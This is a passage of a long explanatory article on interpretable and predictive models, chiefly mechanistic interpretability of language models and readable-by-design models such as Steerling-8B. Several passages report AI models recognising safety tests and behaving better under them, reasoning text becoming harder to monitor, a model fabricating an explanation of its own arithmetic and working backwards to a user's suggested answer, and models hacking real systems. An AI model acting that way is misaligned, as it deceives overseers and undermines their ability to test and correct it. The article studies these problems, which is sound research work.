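where $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1 and differs from person to person. Say the first and fourth experts like product A, and all but the first like product B. Counting favours B by three to two. The first bracket favours A by 1.125 to 0.875. The formula predicts A for anyone whose $\sigma$ is above 0.8.

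The new formula is a sum of weighted ratings, although Binz and colleagues take the result as evidence that people combine two rules of thumb rather than adding up weighted ratings. With $\sigma=0.9$, for example, the weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. The original study's weighted strategy fitted worse because its fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 decline much more slowly. We can't tell from the choices whether a person blends two rules or simply trusts the best expert far more than the others. The team also used the same participants to find the exceptions and to score the new formula, so a new experiment would be a better test.

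The third method is to make the predictive model small enough to understand. In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained recurrent networks, which carry a few numbers forward from one choice to the next, on six reward-learning tasks. Networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than the classical theories did, and as well as larger networks did.

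A network with one unit has a memory of one number, so researchers can plot how that number changes after a win or a loss. The standard theory of learning gives a prediction for this plot. It says that a person's estimate $V$ of what an option pays moves part of the way towards each new reward $r$:

$$V\leftarrow V+a\,(r-V)$$

With $a=0.5$, an estimate of 0.4 rises to 0.7 after a reward of 1. The change is always a straight line when plotted against $V$. If the network's plot bends, the bend shows which experiences people learn from more or less than the theory predicts.

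Other teams search directly for readable programs, much as symbolic regression searches for formulas. In GeCCo, a system described by Milena Rmus and colleagues in 2025, a language model writes candidate theories as short pieces of code with a few adjustable parameters. Oh and Gobet report that the resulting theories matched or beat both Centaur and the best theories people had written. Another team ran a similar search on a reward-learning task and found programs that beat the leading theories for each of three species. If these results hold up more widely, researchers would need the opaque model mainly to judge when to stop searching.

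### The argument among neuroscientists

Some scientists doubt that predictive models belong in this work. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told The New York Times that we can learn little about the mind from Centaur's predictions because nobody used a theory of cognition to build it. "Prediction in this context is a red herring", she said. Her objection is fair if Centaur is treated as a theory, but the product-rating example shows that researchers can still use a model built without a theory to find a mistake in one.

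The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* presents both sides of the question. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's four-variable equations predicted the shape of the nerve impulse and explained it by the flow of sodium and potassium. Large artificial neural networks now predict without explaining. The article suggests that the public probably wouldn't mind. The main American science agencies get about 250 times as much money as the national arts endowment, presumably because people want treatments, and a stimulation pattern that stops seizures is valuable even if nobody knows why it works.

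It argues that understanding is valuable because a compact theory can apply far beyond the subject it was developed to explain. For example, psychologists used experiments on perception to develop the theory that people make decisions by gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold. Neuroscientists later found that this theory also accounted for the gradually rising activity of single neurons.

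Opaque models trained on behaviour can also help predict brain activity, up to a point. Centaur was trained only on people's choices, yet Binz and colleagues predicted brain scans better from its internal values than from Llama's or from those of a conventional theory. But their predictions were most accurate in the part of the brain that moves the right hand, which participants used to press the keys, and Da Pelo and colleagues found similar agreement with brain scans in models without Centaur's training. Neuroscientists learned from the threshold theory what to look for in a neuron, which they can't learn from a correlation between a model's internal values and brain scans.

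AI systems can now do some of the work of reducing a large data set to a compact theory, which the article also describes as still a human activity. GeCCo writes whole theories, and DeepSeek-R1 proposed the first rule for the product ratings, although people had to notice what the ten exceptions had in common.

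## Language models: working out what a trained network does

Many researchers who study language models want to understand the model itself, whereas in the earlier cases the model represented something else, such as a patient's illness or a planet's orbit. A language model's developers know how they designed and trained it, and they can read every number inside it, but they can't tell from this how it arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore build a second, simpler model of the first. Like LIME and SHAP, this is a post-hoc explanation, but it is meant to describe the network's internal steps, not just how much each input mattered.

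Experiments are easier on language models than on proteins or people, because researchers can record any internal value, change it, and run the same sentence again. In the protein debate, Oh and Jin argued that a perfectly faithful explanation of a network can still be wrong about the world. That objection doesn't apply here, because researchers only need the explanation to be faithful to the network itself.

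### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. Layers of neurons then process each list separately, and the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

An obvious first step is to find out what each neuron responds to. This worked fairly well for networks that classify images, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers found, for example, a neuron for cars that responded to wheels underneath. In language models they found a few neurons that were easy to interpret, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which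 the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose a network represents three concepts by these pairs of neuron values:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only A is present, the neurons' values are (1, 0). A reader can identify the concept by multiplying these values by the corresponding numbers in each row of the table and adding the products. A scores 1, while B and C each score −0.5, so only A's score is above zero. Neither neuron stands for a single concept, but anyone who knows the three rows can tell which concept is present. The scheme fails if all three are present together, because the rows add up to zero. It depends on few concepts being active at once, which is plausible for language because most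 sentences are unrelated to most topics.

Nobody knows the rows of a real network in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to find them. It takes in the neuron values $x$, converts them into a much longer list of *features* $a$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from those:

$$a=\text{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d a+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ plays the part of one row in the table above. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise

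$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second makes every active feature costly, so the program learns to describe each moment with a few of them. With a larger $\lambda$ fewer features are active, but the reconstruction gets worse. (Developers also fix the length of the columns of $W_d$, because otherwise the program could avoid the penalty by shrinking the features and lengthening the columns.)

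Nothing in this formula refers to meaning, so researchers name a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. Many features fit a human concept. Amodei's examples include hedging or hesitating, and genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts.

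### Linking features into a graph

A list of features doesn't show how they affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, added those links with a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the values it is given, whereas a transcoder predicts what a layer of neurons will output from what goes into it, so its features can replace the neurons. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later layers as well as its own. The loss has the same two parts, summed over the layers $\ell$:

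$$\sum_\ell\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_i^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the actual output of the neurons, $\hat y^\ell$ is the prediction, $w_i^\ell$ are the weights through which feature $i$ acts on later layers, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of the active features.

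The researchers analyse one prompt at a time:

1. They run the language model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. They replace the neurons with the transcoder's features. Wherever the features predict the neurons' output wrongly, they add an error term that makes up the difference. They also hold the attention layers to the pattern they recorded.
3. The links between features now involve only multiplication and addition. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and its link to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, it contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to $t$, and the contributions add up to $t$'s whole input. The features and their contributions make a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer.
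4. They remove the weakest parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Then they group similar features by hand.
5. They go back to the original language model, suppress or boost one of the groups, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, which might get the same answer in another way.

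### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. In one example, Haiku works on $36+59$ in several ways at once, rather than adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as people learn to do at school. One group of features responds to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and produces a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. Another group responds to the last digits, 6 and 9, and produces a last digit of 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

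Some features, such as the one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues can explain why the network needs them. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total $f$ is above zero. When the inputs are two numbers, each makes its own separate contribution, and therefore

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

A feature that was active for both $1+4$ and $2+3$ would make the left side positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive, so the feature would also respond to $1+3$ or $2+4$, neither of which equals 5. A single step therefore can't detect every pair that adds up to 5 without responding to other pairs, and the table entries provide an intermediate step.

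The results of the interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place, while the tens digit stayed the same. By that logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since $6+6=12$, but Haiku answered 91. The experiments support the claim that Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size separately, but the researchers couldn't always predict the exact answer.

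The same table entry was also active in a list of scientific references, where it helped Haiku predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the entry for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Haiku had reached the correct total by a different method, so a user who trusted this explanation would have been wrong about how it added. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a different process.

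Haiku's reasoning was more familiar in a medical example. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the researchers hadn't mentioned it. When they suppressed those features, Haiku suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit gallbladder trouble, a diagnosis that other features represented. They warn that this was a textbook case. In another, about a man with swollen ankles, they couldn't tell whether Haiku was weighing two diagnoses against each other.

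The best-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku's features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with those for "capital" to produce "Austin", although a shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributes. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Researchers later found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. *ADAG* (2026) uses such prompts to test a program that groups and labels features automatically.

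Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say that even these explanations capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What the simpler model leaves out

The transcoder is only an approximation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a small 18-layer language model with features, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They left out easy tokens, which the model predicted with more than 80% confidence, and those it got wrong. On Haiku they used 30 million features, and the error in rebuilding the neurons' outputs was still 21.7%.

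An error of that size can be more serious than it sounds. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing.

The error terms make the graph add up exactly, but nobody can interpret them, and they sometimes hide what matters most. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all of the graph for the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful. The transcoder probably did badly because such text is rare in its training data, but people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual text.

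The method also records where the attention layers move information but doesn't explain why. Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the option for 1945. The graph showed that Haiku picked B because it had internally marked B as correct. It didn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was right, because that step happened in the attention layers.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that each feature was active in only some of them. Features from larger transcoders tended to be even narrower. A larger transcoder reproduces the model better, but it breaks concepts into smaller pieces that people have to put back together by hand.

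### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation may reproduce a network's answers perfectly. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true.

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks that compute logical functions and are small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several incompatible algorithms also passed the usual causal tests of whether a network's internal values correspond to an algorithm's steps. This resembles Breiman's Rashomon effect, in which different models fit the same data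 equally well.

It's unclear how far this applies to language models, where nobody could list all the candidates. But researchers have identified one way transcoders can choose the wrong candidate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a toy network whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because a shortcut may need fewer active features than a chain. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that two types of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour of a real language model.

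This is a reason to be cautious about any graph that shows a model reaching its answer without intermediate steps. The Dallas result is less open to this doubt, because the penalty would be more likely to hide a real Texas step than to produce a false one, and because swapping Texas for California changed the original model's answer. For the same reason, a swap that changes the model's final answer is better evidence than agreement between a graph and the transcoder that produced it. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to internal values in the replacement and the original model, then compared the effects. These were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

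### When a simpler tool works better

Some researchers began testing whether the features were useful instead of asking how complete they were. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which researchers also used to look for forces in the planetary networks. Each probe was in effect a logistic regression on the model's internal values. The probes did better and took little computation to train. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

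Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Probes that used an autoencoder's features did not consistently beat probes on the raw values, even under difficult conditions. Simple methods could also find misleading correlations and poor data about as well as autoencoders, which had seemed promising for both tasks. Efron's warning about researchers who neglect "the dull old standard" applies here too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers add that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

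One likely reason for these results is that an autoencoder discards whatever it fails to rebuild, while a probe can use everything. The probe is also trained on labelled examples of the concept it detects, which limits what the results show. Nobody would have trained a probe for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" without already suspecting that Haiku added numbers this way. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis once somebody has one, but they expect that finding the hypothesis will often be the hardest part. Similarly, a hospital with a neural network for pneumonia could have tested for the asthma error but would have had no reason to suspect it.

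### What should researchers aim for?

Amodei published his case for understanding models a few weeks after the circuit studies. His main worry was that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. He argued that testing such a model from the outside is unreliable because it may deceive its testers too, and compared this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's problems, and said he would bet on having one within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

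Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) that the search for mechanisms will probably fail. They compare language models to weather systems and brains, which scientists don't explain by tracing every molecule or neuron. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, they say, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A short summary would also leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

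They also list several disappointing results. One kind of saliency map hardly changed after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on different text. Researchers studying DeepMind's Chinchilla took months to find the parts responsible for one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

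The weather comparison supports only part of their conclusion, because forecasters ignore molecules but still use a mechanism, stated in terms of pressure, wind and heat. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns. This approach still describes the network's insides, though more coarsely, rather than only testing its behaviour. The argument from compression is strong against a short account of a whole model but weaker against a short account of one answer, such as 95. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the premise that Hendrycks and Hiscott question, that networks contain explanations which people can extract and understand. The circuit studies support this premise for some prompts, but the other three-quarters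 remain a problem, especially if rare cases are the dangerous ones.

By the end of 2025, some leading researchers had moved towards a compromise. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges its methods by measurable progress on those problems, whether or not the methods lead to a full explanation.

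Their motivating example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had unexpectedly scored 0% on Anthropic's usual tests for misbehaviour. The auditors suspected that the model recognised the tests, so they altered its internal values to suppress that recognition and ran the tests again. Some misbehaviour then returned. The auditors needed to find and change one pattern in the network, but didn't have to know how the network used it. The example supports both Amodei's point that behaviour can mislead and Hendrycks and Hiscott's point that people can make progress without tracing mechanisms. However, a method can keep improving on a measurable task after the task has stopped reflecting the danger it was chosen to represent.

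### Reading what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. Haiku's account of its addition, by contrast, came after the answer. Reasoning written beforehand becomes part of the text from which the model produces its answer, so it can affect the result, and a model may be unable to solve long problems without it. But it can still mislead readers. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

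Developers can also accidentally make written reasoning less informative. In October 2026 Google reported that penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning had made the shortcuts less visible. Someone monitoring only the text could mistake that for better behaviour.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models need it less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims to understand networks completely. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into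 words. Another reason for the change is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory, for example by hacking real people's systems, and investigators want to know what led to it.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* an improvement to the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The lens measures how slight changes to the values at one layer affect later layers, averaged over many pieces of text. This produces a single table of weights for each layer, which is far simpler than a graph of features. The improved version drops text that gives noisy measurements, and it shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

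Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved from seeking a complete understanding of models to using tools that explain them partially, but neither has concluded that tests of behaviour are enough. A partial explanation is most useful when it reveals something. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

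Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that an inspection of its internal values would reveal the tendency 30% of the time, with no false alarms. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of danger is still

$$\frac{0.1\times0.7}{0.1\times0.7+0.9}\approx7\%$$

An inspection that caught 90% of dangerous tendencies would lower the chance that a model that passed was dangerous to about 1%. The same formula applies to behavioural tests, but if a model can recognise a test, the test may catch almost none of the tendencies the model would hide. Inspection and behavioural tests are more useful together if they miss different things. If a behavioural test independently caught half of all dangerous tendencies, a model that passed both would have about a 4% chance of being dangerous.

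## Language models built to be readable

Rudin advised courts and hospitals to build readable models from the start. Nobody has done this for a whole large language model, but one group made the last step of a fairly large model readable, and another trained small models with so few connections that people can trace them.

### Predicting through named concepts

The first group used a *concept bottleneck*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020. A network turns its input $x$ into scores $c_i$ for concepts that people have named, and then predicts from a weighted sum of those scores and nothing else:

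$$\hat y=b+\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x)$$

One of Koh's tasks was to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees. The training data need two kinds of label, the concepts visible in each X-ray and the final grade, and training penalises errors in both. With made-up numbers, the prediction for one knee might look like this:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
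| Bone spurs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hardened bone | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With a constant $b$ of 0.2, the grade is 2.4. A radiologist who thinks the joint space is hardly narrowed can change the 0.8 to 0.2, and the grade falls to 1.2. But nobody can read how the model got 0.8 from the X-ray, because the part that produces it is an ordinary opaque network.

A score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which is called *leakage*. Suppose patients at one hospital tend to have worse arthritis, and the network can recognise that hospital's X-rays by a marker in the corner. Raising these patients' joint-space scores from 0.8 to 0.9 would make their final grades more accurate, so training may encourage it. Each of those grades then rises by 0.2, and the table lists the whole rise under narrowing. The arithmetic is right, and changing the score still has exactly the effect that the table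 implies, but the score's name is wrong, or at least incomplete, because the score also reflects which hospital took the X-ray.

### How Steerling-8B works

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck and about 8 billion adjustable numbers. Their company, Guide Labs, released it in February 2026. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) still called it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

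The team needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text, which is far too much for people to label. They automated the work:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with short phrases. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. The language model rated how well the tags in each cluster fitted together, and the team dropped about 17,000 clusters that did badly.
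3. The language model named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, 38% of them scientific.
4. A smaller network learned to assign the concepts and labelled the training text, some 11 billion passages.

Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens. An ordinary language model scores every possible token directly from $h$, the list of numbers that its transformer produces at each position. Steerling first splits $h$ into three parts:

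$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

The $k_i$ are scores between 0 and 1 for the known concepts, the ones in the library. The $u_j$ are scores for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and which the model forms during training. Each concept has its own list of numbers, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts fail to account for. The score for a token $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, with weights $W_y$, so it splits in the same way:

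$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here is an invented breakdown for the token "insulin" in a sentence about a prescription:

| Part | Concept score | Effect on "insulin" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes treatment (known) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Clinical tone (known) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Unknown concept | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.6 |

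The total is 4.8. Deleting the first row would lower it to 2.1 and make "insulin" about 15 times less likely relative to a token that the deletion doesn't affect ($e^{2.7}\approx15$).

Training rewards Steerling for filling in the right tokens and for scoring the known concepts correctly. It also trains the unknown concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, without repeating them. The labels apply to passages, not single tokens, so the program calculates the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage. If a concept's scores at three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, that probability is $1-0.5\times0.8\times0.9=0.64$.

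To limit leakage, the developers replaced the model's own scores for known concepts with the true labels, always at first and later half the time. In a trial with a smaller model, they instead reduced the replacement rate to zero. The model predicted text just as well, but the tokens each concept promoted matched the concept's name much less closely (about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7).

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens. A second run of 150 billion tokens added more mathematics and code, and phased out the true labels completely. It also limited each prediction to the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so a person has at most 160 contributions to read.

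### What transparency cost

Madsen and colleagues measured the bottleneck's effect on performance by training two types of small language model with and without it, using several amounts of compute. The bottleneck made a small difference that did not grow with scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had called this a "fixed tax" in an earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. One reason the difference does not grow is that the library stays the same size while the rest of the network gets larger. The bottleneck makes up 89% of the smallest model and about 4% of Steerling, and the researchers expect it to make up less than 1% of the largest models.

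Madsen and colleagues say this result holds over a thousandfold range of computing. But by their own figures, the largest model in these comparisons used only about 50 times as much computing as the smallest. Steerling used nearly 250 times as much as that largest model, and there is no matching model without a bottleneck to compare it with. The team used the small models with bottlenecks to predict that Steerling's error would be 2.61. It was 2.72, which means that Steerling typically gave the right token about 10% less probability than expected. So there is direct evidence that the bottleneck adds a fixed amount of error in small models, but extending this to large models is an extrapolation that has held up fairly well in one test.

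Comparisons with other companies' models are less informative about how much readability lowers performance, because those models also had different data and more training. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 10% below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. It scored higher than the two oldest, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, and 23% lower than the best, OLMo 2. After Guide Labs trained Steerling to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of five comparable models. All of the other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these results don't show how a readable model would do against the best models of 2026.

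### How much of Steerling can people read?

The final sum is readable, but the transformer that produces the concept scores is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, promising a correct account of which concepts contributed to an output, not of every neuron. If Steerling were adding 36 and 59, its breakdown might show that a concept for arithmetic had made numbers more likely, but it wouldn't show how the model arrived at 95. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku partly revealed how that model did so. The credit model from Rudin's team had a smaller gap of this kind, since it used a score that someone else had calculated.

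The breakdown is exact by definition because the residual is whatever is left over. If someone subtracted 160 random lists of numbers from the $h$ of any language model and called the rest a residual, the contributions would still add up exactly. The breakdown is useful only if the residual is small and the concepts match their names.

Madsen and colleagues measure the first of these by comparing the sizes of the three parts:

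$$\text{concept share}=\frac{|\text{known}|+|\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}|+|\text{unknown}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

In the "insulin" example this share is $(3.0+1.2)/4.8=87.5\%$. Steerling's average was 87.6% after the second training run and 89.3% after instruction training. These figures combine the known and unknown concepts, so they don't measure how much of a prediction goes through the concepts in the library. The share would also be 87.5% if the known concepts had contributed 0.3 and the unknown ones 3.9. In a trial with smaller models, giving the unknown concepts a larger table of numbers raised the share from about 80% to 90%, which suggests that the unknown concepts contribute a good deal of it.

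The measure also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. If the known concepts add 5 points, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 90%, even though the residual accounts for half of the final score of 2.

Guide Labs' first design had no residual. When the team trained smaller models without one, the concept share was 100% by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was about 31%, compared with 36% for models with a residual. Guessing gets 25%, so leaving out the residual removed nearly half of the improvement over guessing. However, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model made little difference on several benchmarks.

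People can sometimes name the unknown concepts afterwards by looking at the tokens each one promotes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists one for British spelling, one for typing errors and one for "you" in six languages. The unknown concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on the company's own measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones. Naming the unknown concepts is a post-hoc explanation, much like naming the features of a sparse autoencoder.

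Guide Labs asked people whether the names of the known concepts made sense. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with a concept, and tried to name the concept. They found 55% of the lists recognisable and 17% incoherent, with the rest in between. Eight people then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

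This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of words. It isn't evidence about leakage, because participants judged words from the labelled text, not Steerling's scores. For Steerling itself, the team had another language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Even a concept whose promoted tokens match its name can respond to something the name leaves out.

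SHAP often tests a model on cases that can't exist. Steerling has a clear advantage here because it was trained entirely to fill in missing tokens, so someone can hide a word and see how the output changes without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Steerling can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. The launch post presented these passages as the data behind the output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that they are similar.

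### Can people correct the model through its concepts?

If the model uses the concepts, changing them should change what it writes. This worked poorly after the main training run. Madsen and colleagues tried to make Steerling write about a chosen concept by adding that concept's numbers to the model's internal values, but about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strong the addition. Training had not included such changes, so the researchers added some to the second run.

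A language model rated the results from 0 to 2. After the second run, the chosen concept scored 1.25 on average and writing quality scored 1.06. Just naming the concept in the prompt, tested on the earlier version, had scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. Editing the model therefore produced more of the concept but noticeably worse writing than prompting did.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct medical mistakes this way. They gave Steerling 132 descriptions of dangerous situations, such as drug interactions, and it missed the danger in 85. For each case, they changed the scores of the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of danger. Surprisingly, the best of the fixed settings they tried was zero for all 20, which corrected 17 of the 85 misses but caused new misses in 25 of the 47 cases it had got right.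 Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, and the difference between the two methods was not significant.

Steerling may do better in a fairer test. The version available at the time had not been trained to follow instructions, and its answers were partly random, so many might have changed without any edit. But Basu and colleagues also tried methods that work on ordinary models. In one such model, Qwen 2.5 7B, they compared the internal values in cases it had caught and cases it had missed, then shifted the values towards those in the cases it had caught. This corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Steerling's built-in controls therefore did worse than controls that researchers worked out after a model was built, although the two were tested on different models.

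### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) worked on the part that Steerling leaves opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell from all of the weights at the start of training to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

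The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. The circuits in these models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

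The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the text needs a closing mark, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit also explains the attention step, unlike the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, while one bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1. They therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. As with the pneumonia model,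 people found the fault by reading the mechanism.
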